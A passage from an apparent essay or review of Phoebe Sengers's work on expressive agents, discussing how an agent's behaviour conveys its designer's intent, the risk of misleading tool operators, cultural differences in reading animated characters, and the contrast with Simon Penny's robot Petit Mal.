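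The agent's show of fear does no harm in a story, since the audience knows it is a performance. Sengers treats the agent as a communication from its designer, and she worried more that people would forget it has one. If an agent looks like an independent being, its users can't question the decisions that someone made in building it. She gave the Graveyard its cartoonish look partly to remind users that someone designed it.

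The reply works less well for tools, to which Sengers also wants to apply the method. A remotely controlled robot might stop because its battery is low but behave as if it had seen an obstacle. Its operator would then try to steer around an obstacle that isn't there, and would have been better off with no explanation. The Expressivator cannot prevent this, because the designer writes both the trigger and the sequence meant to express it, though keeping the two close together makes a mismatch easier to find. Sengers's proposed test would not detect the problem, because it compares the user's answer with the designer's intention, and the operator would have understood what the designer meant to convey. For a tool, researchers would also need to check whether people can predict what the machine does next.

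### Room for more than one reading

Bruner holds that people construct a story from their own experience and culture, which creates another difficulty for Sengers. She saw this at a Fujitsu demonstration in which animated mushroom people danced to the user's baton. The user kept them dancing for hours, until they were exhausted and furious. Sengers thought it implausible that they did not leave, and someone told her that in Japan leaving would be rude. The designers had given the mushroom people a reason to stay, but she could not see it. She admits that she designed the Patient for people who think like her.

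Sengers also criticises designers who deliver a finished story and leave the audience no room to interpret it, but concedes, "that is exactly what I do here." She contrasts this with *Petit Mal*, a robot by the artist Simon Penny. It only navigates and avoids obstacles, but people see much more complex behaviour in it, and Penny wanted them to be free to do so. Sengers finds it livelier than the Patient. However, she suspects that more complex behaviours would narrow the range of interpretations, and suggests that designers try something between the two approaches.

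Her method can allow for some of this freedom. When the Patient starts to exercise, people need to see that it does so because the Overseer has caught it reading at exercise time, but they can disagree about whether the Patient is pitiful or funny, or what the junkyard stands for. A study could ask them only about the change in behaviour.
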